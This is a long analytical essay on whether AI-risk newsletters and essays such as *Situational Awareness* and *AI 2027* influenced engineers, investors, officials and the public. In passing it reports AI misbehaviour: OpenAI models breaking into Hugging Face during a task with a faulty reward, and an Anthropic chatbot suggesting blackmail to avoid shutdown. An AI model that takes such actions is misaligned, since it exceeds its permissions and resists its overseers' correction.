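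The respondents are self-selected, and those who like the blog most are probably the most likely to answer. Given how many free subscribers the blog gains each year, the respondents can only be a small minority of its readers. Someone who skims one essay a month and disagrees with it is unlikely to have taken part.

The survey's question about ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink, shows how large the effect could be. Alexander asked the 113 respondents who had used it to describe what happened. Only 37 did, and 13 of them (35%) reported long-term benefits. The true share would be 12% if none of the people who didn't answer had benefited, and 79% if all of them had. The lower end seems more realistic, because people with a dramatic story are more likely to write it down. Answers to a question about whether a newsletter had changed readers' lives would be skewed in the same way.

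Alexander also found that he had misjudged his readers from their comments. Whenever he wrote about crime, commenters seemed to demand the harshest possible punishments, yet 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence. Commenters are a smaller and less typical group than survey respondents, who in turn differ from people who only read. Lab employees or policy staff who comment are therefore a poor guide to what their colleagues think.

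The survey also includes a rare measure of persuasion. Before the 2024 American elections, the blog offered voting guides for some cities. Among respondents who voted and had a guide for their city, about 50% said it had changed their vote, 30% had not found it convincing, and 20% hadn't known about it. Of those who knew about the guides, then, more than 60% said a guide had changed their vote. Alexander concluded that the guides had changed about 500 people's votes, which implies a group of roughly 1,000 if all 500 took the survey.

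That is a remarkable rate, even if some people exaggerated, but it would be a mistake to expect anything like it for AI risk. Most voters know almost nothing about a candidate for a minor local office, so they have no opinion to give up and good reason to adopt one from someone they trust. The guide also told them exactly what to do within a few weeks, and they could do it alone. A respondent could count as persuaded after changing just one vote on a long ballot. Someone who reads an essay on misaligned AI often has a view already, and it is unclear what a convinced dentist or accountant should do next.

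The result does suggest where these writers might have a measurable effect. After the Hugging Face breach, Alexander linked to a template for writing to members of Congress. Any American reader could carry out that specific request in ten minutes, and Alexander could ask in a future survey how many did. That would be more useful than asking whether the blog had made people more worried.

### What changed one programmer's mind

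Engineers are the easiest group to find examples of because many of them blog. Fernando Borretti, a programmer, used to be generally optimistic about AI and is now extremely concerned. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), he goes through his old beliefs one at a time to explain why he changed his mind.

He had assumed that people would still have something to do after AGI, or could at least live comfortably on a state income. Then he started thinking about politics. Workers have some power over a government because they can sabotage machines or stop deliveries. If AI does all the work and fights the wars, a government has much less reason to keep paying people who can no longer threaten it.

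He had also hoped that engineers could solve alignment by ordinary trial and error. Early language models were encouraging because they understood human morality well enough to explain it and were too weak to do much damage. He thinks this changed around 2024, when developers began to depend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. In his view, such models "work exactly like Yudkowsky says", and serious misbehaviour has become more common as they have improved.

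The last change took longer, through what Borretti describes as a slow accumulation of tiny pieces of evidence. He had believed people would want to stay in control of AI, but he noticed how readily they were giving up that control. He read a paper against using language models in mathematics and concluded that a language model had written it. Programmers he knew of had stopped discussing compilers and talked about prompts instead. People in online arguments had begun to post ChatGPT's refutations without checking them.

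Borretti doesn't credit any newsletter, and Yudkowsky is the only person from the rationalist community he mentions. The essay therefore fits poorly with the claim that these writers persuade engineers. Borretti changed his view on control mostly because of what he saw around him, and he worked out the political argument in several essays of his own.

The newsletters could still have influenced Borretti. He didn't witness the incidents of misalignment that worried him, so he must have learned about them somewhere. He also knew Yudkowsky's account of how such systems behave before he accepted it. Perhaps the community's writing mostly gives people a theory that they don't believe until later events make it convincing. If so, a reader survey would miss most of the effect, because people would credit the events. But that explanation is convenient for the writers, who could claim some responsibility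 for anyone who became worried. Borretti's essay is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

### Researchers and lab staff

AI researchers as a whole are less preoccupied with extinction than Borretti is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and the share was about the same in universities and companies. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI, and many more worried about how people use the technology after its release.

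The share is low partly because of the question. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2040 might still name fraud or surveillance, because those are happening now. Even Alexander might have had trouble choosing. But if these newsletters had persuaded most AI researchers that extinction was the field's main problem, the share would surely be higher than 3%.

Frontier lab staff are a small and unusual part of that field, and there is better evidence that they share the newsletters' concerns. More than 1,000 of them signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI. It is harder to show that the newsletters influenced them. Several labs hired from the rationalist and EA communities from the start, so many employees would have known the arguments before they joined. Staff also see their own models misbehave, sometimes before outsiders do.

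The replies from Anthropic staff that Mowshowitz printed in his review of Opus 4.7 show only that those staff read X. If any of his private conversations about the review were with people at Anthropic, at least some of them cared what he was going to write, but they could care about a bad review without changing how they train a model.

### Situational Awareness

Investors have acted on one essay more visibly than any lab has acted on a newsletter. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published that June, that AGI was close and that hardly anyone outside a small circle understood what was coming. He had worked at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that supported EA causes, and then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over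 an alleged leak, but he disputes the company's account.

His main argument is a calculation in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms were adding about as much. Together they come to a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from roughly a preschooler's level to a smart high-schooler's. Another jump of that size would lead to AGI, so he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

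The growth rates are easier to defend than the school ages. GPT-4 could pass exams that few high-schoolers could pass, but it failed at things a small child can do, so it is unclear what the next step up would be. The calculation also doesn't show that each further tenfold increase will add as much ability as the last one did.

Later chapters cover the forecast's consequences. AI systems would automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. Companies would build computing clusters costing up to a trillion dollars, and American electricity production would have to grow by tens of percent. Aschenbrenner also warned that the labs were poorly defended against spies, that nobody knew how to control an AI smarter than its makers, and that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China. He expected the American government to eventually take charge.

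Much of Aschenbrenner's essay came from inside the industry. In his acknowledgements, he thanks OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and several other researchers for "formative discussions", along with Dwarkesh Patel and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He also lists "SF-gossip" among his sources. Lab staff may have learned little from the essay, since it partly repeated their own conversations to outsiders.

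The essay also reached a wider audience than most writing of its kind. According to Fortune (2025), long essays on AI risk usually disappear after a short debate on forums such as LessWrong. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, thought "Oh man, another one" when he saw it, but found it much more compelling than he expected. By November 2024 it was in teaching slides at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana (*Situational Awareness*, 2024). The lecturer may have wanted students to criticise it, but it still reached future engineers who might never have opened LessWrong.

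### The fund

Aschenbrenner introduced the essay by writing, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI," which is how an investor describes a chance to make money. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized the essay that June and already described him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. So he was starting the firm at about the time he published. Every reader he convinced was a possible client, so the essay also worked as an advertisement, though he may have believed all of it.

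Leopold Aschenbrenner named his hedge fund after his essay *Situational Awareness*. Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and the trading firm Jane Street, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. By October 2025, the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund shows* (2025) described the fund as based largely on the essay.

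The investment in Aschenbrenner's fund is unusually good evidence that writing about advanced AI affected a decision. He had never invested professionally, so his backers were mostly paying for his ideas about AI and his contacts. It is less clear that the essay changed their minds, since people like the Collisons and Gross already knew plenty about AI and may have backed him because he agreed with them.

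The later money is weaker evidence of readership. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, which would have turned $1.5 billion into about $8 billion. Every reported peak for the fund's size is far higher. Some of the difference could be profit from late 2025 or borrowed money, but new investors probably supplied part of it, and by then they could see the fund's returns. IBTimes UK reported that others copied the trades listed in the fund's regulatory filings, which they could do without reading 165 pages on superintelligence.

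Aschenbrenner put the money into chip and memory makers, power companies and data centers, and he borrowed heavily to buy more. The fund gained 270% from January to May, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* If that and the half-year figure are both right, the fund grew by about 46% in June. AI shares fell sharply in July. Goldman Sachs demanded repayment of its loans, and the fund had to sell about $20 billion of stock within 30 hours, much of it to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel at a discount.

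Reports of the fund's size differ a lot, perhaps because some of them include assets bought with borrowed money.

| Source | Peak in 2026 | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), from the Financial Times | More than $20 billion | More than $10 billion, in November |
| Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'*, partly from the New York Times | About $30 billion | About $8 billion |
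| Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, from CNBC | $45 billion | About $10 billion |

The November figure is the most recent. By then Aschenbrenner was discussing a return to borrowing and planning to hire a chief risk officer.

The fund lost 65% after fees between July and September but was still up 88.5% for the year. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September* (2026) illustrates this with £100 invested in January, which grew to £539 by the end of June and then shrank to about £189. The same sum invested on 1 July would have shrunk to £35. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* recounts that Aschenbrenner afterwards assured investors he had learned his lesson, saying of the risk to the fund, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong,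 never."

These results don't show whether the essay is right, because shares in chip companies can rise for years without AGI arriving and can crash in a month when it is getting closer. Aschenbrenner still expects very fast growth. The fund's less cautious projection puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, while analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for the full year. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

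Readers can accept everything a writer says about AI timelines and respond by financing the technology the writer fears, which is uncomfortable for people who want writing about AI to make the world more careful. Investors could use the forecast of rapid growth in Aschenbrenner's essay and ignore the chapter on controlling superintelligence, because only the forecast helped them decide what to buy. His fund then put money into building AI faster, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. This was consistent with his views, since he wanted America to build these systems before China did.

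### Policy staff

Aaronson told Fortune he had thought that "some general or national security person" would read *Situational Awareness* and decide that it required action. The Straits Times later wrote that the essay had gained traction among policymakers in Washington, but didn't name any. Both claims are believable, though the first is a prediction and the second is a reporter's general impression.

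Some people in AI policy certainly read these newsletters. Wildeford, the contest winner, is a leader at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He also writes a blog that Alexander relies on for geopolitics, and Mowshowitz quotes him. He would count as a reader in any survey, but he is also one of the newsletters' sources and came from the same movement, so his readership doesn't show that they reached someone new.

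Dean Ball's career is better evidence of influence, although it isn't evidence about readers. He was already writing *Hyperdimensional* when he joined the White House, where he helped draft the AI Action Plan. The newsletter may well have helped him get the job, but so may his years at think tanks. In that job, he could write his ideas into policy directly. The plan is mostly about building AI faster, with some support for research on understanding and controlling it. Ball is the only writer in the group known to have drafted White House policy, and he had opposed SB 1047, which several of the others wanted.

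Vice-President JD Vance is the most senior reader on record. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, that he had read *AI 2027*, which was then less than two months old. His own public statement is much better evidence of reading than a subscriber list or a friend's recollection.

The Douthat interview is poor evidence that *AI 2027* persuaded Vance. Three months earlier, Vance had told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might carry on. The officials in *AI 2027* face almost the same choice, and Kokotajlo's team presumably hoped that readers in government would see the vote to continue as a warning. Vance may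 have seen it that way and still thought that stopping alone was worse, or he may have found his existing worry about China confirmed.

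## Whether the writing widened the audience for AI risk

Vance may have found *AI 2027* through a link from Astral Codex Ten, but he could just as easily have heard about it from an aide, a friend in Silicon Valley or Douthat himself. The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the newsletters and essays brought AI risk to new people, because someone can pick up an idea third-hand and never learn who first wrote it down.

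The most favorable view is that these writers reached journalists, officials and other commentators, who passed the ideas on. Critics inside the AI safety movement say the ideas stayed among people who already knew its vocabulary. A harsher view is that the ideas reached powerful people and helped start the race to build advanced AI. The wider public may have learned about AI risk mostly from magazines, viral posts and YouTube. Several of these views could be true at once, because an idea can reach a vice-president and the founder of a lab without reaching most voters.

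### Columnists and politicians

A newsletter writer can reach a wide audience through a few readers who have large audiences of their own. The best example is Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Most of Douthat's audience has presumably never visited LessWrong, but the interview let them hear from Kokotajlo directly. Kokotajlo was also an unusually good guest because he had worked at OpenAI and had a story with dates in it, which is much easier to turn into an interview than a weekly roundup.

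Senator Bernie Sanders is another example, though personal meetings seem to have mattered more than anything he read. In February 2026, he met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the institute's Berkeley offices, Transformer reported. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he also appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who started the non-profit Palisade Research. That August, he sent the labs his letter about their promises to halt.

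Sanders may have needed little persuading. Transformer wrote that it was no accident he took up AI risk before other politicians, since so much of his politics is about unaccountable billionaires. There is no sign that he reads the newsletters, though they may have helped indirectly. In July, Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 1* mentioned Palisade and a San Francisco protest in its "Get Involved" section. Such mentions can help groups that talk to politicians find staff and supporters, but they mostly appeal to readers who are already convinced.

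Journalists had picked up the ideas by the middle of 2024. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) described the doomer story as one of the most prominent narratives about AGI in the popular media. The article was hostile, so the description was not meant to flatter the movement, although critics also tend to exaggerate the importance of what they attack. It is less clear that bloggers deserve the credit, because Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton had both endorsed the worry and most reporters prefer to quote famous scientists.

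News events also helped widen the audience. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, many mainstream outlets said the models had gone rogue. *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, quoted David Krueger, who refused to praise OpenAI for its openness while it was still putting his life at risk. It also quoted Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who objected that words like "rogue" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the company had set. Within days, people who had never heard of Mowshowitz could therefore follow a real argument about misalignment. The break-in would have made the news without any newsletter, and the idea of a rogue AI owes at least as much to science fiction as to LessWrong.

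A count of newspaper citations would probably understate how often reporters draw on these writers, because a careful reporter who finds a story in a newsletter will cite the original document instead.

### A field talking to itself

In March 2026, protesters rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the reason OpenAI's board gave for firing Altman in 2023. Passers-by who didn't follow OpenAI's boardroom politics would not have understood it.

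Transformer argues that the field deliberately kept the public out. For years, its members talked to researchers, executives and policymakers, and saw little reason to explain AGI to people who would never draft a policy. They also worried that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. That worry was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about existential risk, partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. The downside, in Transformer's view, was that the public heard about AI from lobbyists and populist politicians instead.

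In a survey from around 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts described big mistakes their community was making. Their main complaints were that it relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thought it put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image. He pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell people who seek influence for good reasons from people who just want power.

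Seventeen people are too few to estimate what the whole field thinks. They were also answering a question about mistakes, so they were bound to name some, and Transformer doesn't report how many experts made each complaint. But they had little to gain from calling their own community insular, which makes the criticism more believable than it would be from an opponent.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found in 2025 that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. According to Transformer, it came last in every demographic group. If the newsletters had changed public opinion much, existential risk should have ranked higher.

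But a ranking doesn't show how worried people are. If 70% of people worried about each of five other problems and 60% worried about extinction, extinction would come last even though most people worried about it. Seismic also has an interest in the result, because evidence that the public doesn't yet understand the danger is a good reason to fund a marketing group.

The order of people's worries also seems to depend on the poll. A commenter on The Argument cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American adults were most concerned that AI would erode human abilities and connections, 18% about the accuracy of information, and only 9% about jobs. Those figures are second-hand. Another reader replied that opinion had since changed and most people were now worried about AI. Pollsters can get different orders depending on whether they ask people to name one worry or rate a list, so the rank of any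 single item is less informative than it seems.

Dislike of AI in general is easier to find. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. These voters could be angry about jobs, deepfakes or a nearby data center without having heard of alignment. Their anger gives safety groups a chance to win support, but it isn't evidence that anyone has absorbed the groups' arguments.

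The polls are also a slightly unfair test of the newsletters. Mowshowitz writes for people who will read 12,000 words about language models, and Transformer is aimed at people in and around government. Neither has failed if the general public can't define misalignment. It would count against them if interested engineers and officials gave up because they couldn't understand the writing. *AI #176 Part 1* has an entry called "Get My Agent On The Line", described as "Fable makes choices, Replit continuously learns". Only readers who know that Fable is an Anthropic model and Replit is a coding company can tell what the entry is about.

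Ladish had to learn to talk about AI risk without jargon. He told an audience in Berkeley that ordinary people don't know the term "mesa-optimizers", which means AI systems that have developed goals of their own during training. So he practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, telling them he was an AI researcher and thought "we might all die". They usually wanted to hear more. His story suggests that the vocabulary puts people off more than the idea does, though the strangers may just have been polite, and he didn't say how many of them believed him.

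### Warnings that inspired the labs

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the people who warned about superintelligence persuaded the wrong audience. Ambitious founders and investors heard that machines could become smarter than people and immensely powerful, and decided to build them.

A good deal of history supports him. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Months later, both helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. When Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, they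 cited ideas about alignment. For several years, effective altruist conferences also let the labs recruit attendees.

Landau-Taylor says he saw this coming in 2013, when he asked two leading rationalists why they wanted to raise awareness of AI risk if it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both agreed this could well happen, and neither explained why the benefits would be greater. Salon made the same accusation in 2024, calling the doomers some of the industry's biggest champions. In the survey of 17 experts, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

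The ideas influenced the founders, but the race might have happened without them. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and large technology companies were soon competing to hire the people who built them. The companies had obvious commercial reasons to continue. Without Yudkowsky's essays, the same race might have happened a few years later, with fewer people at the labs who thought about safety, or it might have been much slower, and there is no way to check which.

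Most of this persuasion also happened before the newsletters existed. Yudkowsky's essays, Bostrom's book, conferences and donors influenced DeepMind and OpenAI years before Mowshowitz began his weekly roundup in 2023. Among later works, *Situational Awareness* fits the accusation best, because Aschenbrenner started a fund based on it. The weekly coverage of system cards and bills doesn't seem to have led anyone to start a lab.

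Landau-Taylor objects to what people outside the subculture did after Yudkowsky's arguments influenced them. The accusation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the writing never left its subculture. If those arguments helped bring about some of the most important companies in the world, they had an enormous effect on outsiders.

He expects the same thing to happen in Washington. If the movement convinces the American government that AI will decide the future, he argues, officials will develop it for the military, as they have with other powerful technologies for the past hundred years, rather than stop it through regulation. Biological weapons are a partial exception. The United States built some, but it gave up its offensive programme in 1969 and later joined a treaty against them.

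His forecast is hard to judge so far. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mostly aims to build AI faster, as he would have predicted. But the White House was hostile to the doomers, so the plan can't be the result of their winning it over. The administration also used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, which was closer to the heavy-handed regulation he thought unlikely.

Landau-Taylor is least convincing when he argues that delay is pointless. He says nobody can explain how slower progress would lead to better decisions. He thinks American institutions have been getting worse, so the government would be less competent to deal with AI in 2032 than in 2027. But most people who want to delay AI want more time for alignment research, which can progress even as the government gets worse. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion, *the failed strategy of artificial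 intelligence doomers*, agreed with some of his criticism but argued that if AI is dangerous, smaller accidents will probably come first, and slower development would leave more time to learn from them. Amodei later made a related argument for pacing AI development.

Landau-Taylor would rather people improve institutions in general, so that officials understand what they regulate and universities have less fraud. This would help with many problems besides AI. It would also take decades, so it would be nearly useless against AI risk unless he is right that nobody has good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

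### A magazine, a viral essay and a resignation

John Sherman is the clearest example of an outsider persuaded by a rationalist's writing. He had spent decades in television and video production in Baltimore and knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which predicted that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would soon die. Sherman is now president of the AI Risk Network and runs a second non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public. This is his own account, given to Transformer, and most readers of the article surely didn't change careers. Still, he found the article in a general news magazine, whereas he would have had to go looking for LessWrong.

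Yudkowsky and Soares have since moved much further in this direction with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience that Soares has toured to promote. Transformer notes that their circle had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. The change suggests that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who had the most reason to trust long online essays, no longer thought such essays were enough.

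In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". It reportedly got more than 80 million views and reached far more people than any of the newsletters. Shumer wrote that AI had crossed an important threshold and could now help to improve itself, and that one recent model seemed to have something like judgement and taste. But his main advice was to start using AI at work, and he said afterwards that he hadn't meant to scare anyone. Critics thought parts of the essay read like an advertisement for paid AI subscriptions. It covered the part of the risk argument about rapid progress but not the part about systems that pursue the wrong goals, so it did more to raise awareness of AI than of existential risk.

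Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September drew even more attention. People could understand it without assessing a technical argument, because someone who gives up a job at a leading lab is probably sincere. It is hard to say whether this counts as a success for the newsletters, because a researcher at Anthropic would have had many chances to hear the community's arguments from colleagues as well as from anything he read. The attention also helped the other side, judging by the surge in attacks on safety advocates that Johnston recorded.

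### Paying for videos

Safety groups now pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science programme, which got 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make material about AI safety and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month.

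The Frame Fellowship trains creators. For eight weeks, its dozen or so fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and some had covered romance novels or climate change. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, says that about 70% of her audience are women and that she has followers in Britain, the United States and East Africa. She thinks they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. Her followers look much more like a new audience than the crowd outside Anthropic did.

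But a fellow could satisfy the rule with videos about automation and never mention extinction. Oganah mostly discusses AI and work, and some sponsored videos are about how fast the technology is improving. Green, whose programme took money from ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel, unpaid. His viewers have therefore heard the argument from someone who believes it and a host who doubts it, which is probably better than hearing it in an advertisement.

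Video also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. The video then got 10 million views. Viewers who remember only the new title may think that an AI has killed someone.

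Spartz worked from the paper itself, and speakers at the fellowship's event in Berkeley encouraged creators to look for ideas in research papers. If that becomes common, creators won't rely much on newsletter writers to interpret the research, though they will still rely on the wider movement, whose donors pay for some of the videos and whose researchers write many of the papers.

### What the numbers count

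The figures below differ so much that they seem to settle which route matters most.

| Item | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation thread | 173 million | Times X showed the thread, by 25 September 2026 |
| Shumer's essay | More than 80 million, reportedly | Views |
| Spartz's video with "murder" in the title | 10 million | YouTube views |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring Ladish | 5.8 million | YouTube views |
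| SciShow episode | 1.8 million | Views |
| Species | More than 300,000 | Channel subscribers |
| *Transformer* | A little over 11,000 | Email subscribers, April 2026 |

These numbers can't be compared directly. A view on X may come from someone who scrolled past the post. A YouTube view comes from someone who started the video, but that person may stop after a minute or be counted again on a later viewing. Website visits can also count the same person more than once.

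Newsletters and videos also take different amounts of their audience's time. If each of Transformer's 11,000 subscribers opened half of 50 weekly issues, they would open 275,000 emails in a year. The SciShow episode has had far more views than that, but someone who has read 25 briefings knows much more about AI policy than someone who has watched one video. The reader could help to draft a bill, while the viewer might be more likely to vote for someone who supports it.

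Even so, the largest figures are too large to dismiss. If only one in 1,000 views of Shumer's essay came from a different person who finished it, 80,000 people read the whole essay, about seven times as many as are on Transformer's list.

Adding up the newsletters' subscribers also overcounts the audience, because many people read more than one. Suppose two newsletters have 30,000 readers each, and 60% of the second newsletter's readers also read the first. Those 18,000 people have already been counted, so the second newsletter adds only 12,000, and the two together reach 42,000 people. If a third newsletter of the same size shares 80% of its readers with at least one of the others, it adds just 6,000, which brings the combined audience to 48,000 people, although the three subscriber counts add up to 90,000.

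The overlap in readership is unknown, but it is probably high among newsletters that recommend and quote each other. Overlap has some value, since people often need to hear an argument several times before they take it seriously. But someone who finds the same forecast in three newsletters may think three writers reached it independently, when all three took it from METR.

A pollster could avoid most of these problems by asking a random sample of adults whether they had heard that AI might cause human extinction, and where they first heard it. Many would misremember or say "the news". But if many named a film or video and almost nobody named a newsletter, that would be fairly good evidence about how the idea had reached them.

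### Experts or a mass movement

Anton Leicht doesn't want AI safety to become a popular movement. As Transformer describes his view, the field's two main assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulating AI, and a badly run campaign could lose both. It would attract people with demands such as a moratorium on data centers or new child safety laws, which may draw crowds but don't necessarily make good policy. To satisfy them all, the movement might become an "omnicause" and drop its original concern, existential risk.

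Leicht admits that his preferred approach leaves a huge gap in understanding between a small group of insiders and everyone else, and he has no solution. He is also wary of simplifying the subject for people who lack the background to contribute much.

Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at Humans First, thinks this attitude amounts to "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that organized groups will decide what goes into them. Because safety advocates can't match the industry's money, he thinks they need allies who can bring votes. He traces worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to a small set of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can restrain. Sherman agrees that advocates have to take "side roads". He wants them to recruit parents and people who live near data centers, who could explain the danger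 in their own communities.

McCoy is right about the industry's money. Its super PAC, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Support from several respected scientists didn't save SB 1047. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law without mass protests, so Leicht can reply that patient work by specialists sometimes succeeds.

His case also assumes that experts agree more than they do. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and companies see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Experts may also be too close to the labs, unlike parents who oppose a data center. Kokotajlo told the newspaper that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

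The risk of violence is the best reason to be careful with a mass campaign. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of the activist group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Posts on a Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Sherman had already made the problem worse by saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him just over two weeks after hiring him. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

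Transformer answers that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives, and that a political organization gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is helpful, but climate activists rarely say that one company could kill everyone within a few years, and a person who believes that may feel there is no time for town meetings. Still, keeping quiet wouldn't remove the risk of violence now that the book and the essays are public.

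Leicht and McCoy disagree most about whether concern about existential risk would survive inside a broad coalition. The early signs support both of them. A declaration that calls for humans to stay in charge and for AI companies to be accountable has drawn endorsements from Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank. That is a wide range of allies, but the declaration's wording is so general that nearly anyone could sign it, and some of the signatories don't share the movement's worst fears.

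A bill such as the FRONTIER Act would be a much better test. Its shutdown power matters a lot to people who worry about losing control of AI, and probably very little to people whose main concern is a data center. If a broad coalition took up the bill, added rules on jobs and children, and kept the shutdown power through the negotiations, McCoy's approach would look sound. Leicht would expect the shutdown power to be among the first things the coalition traded away.
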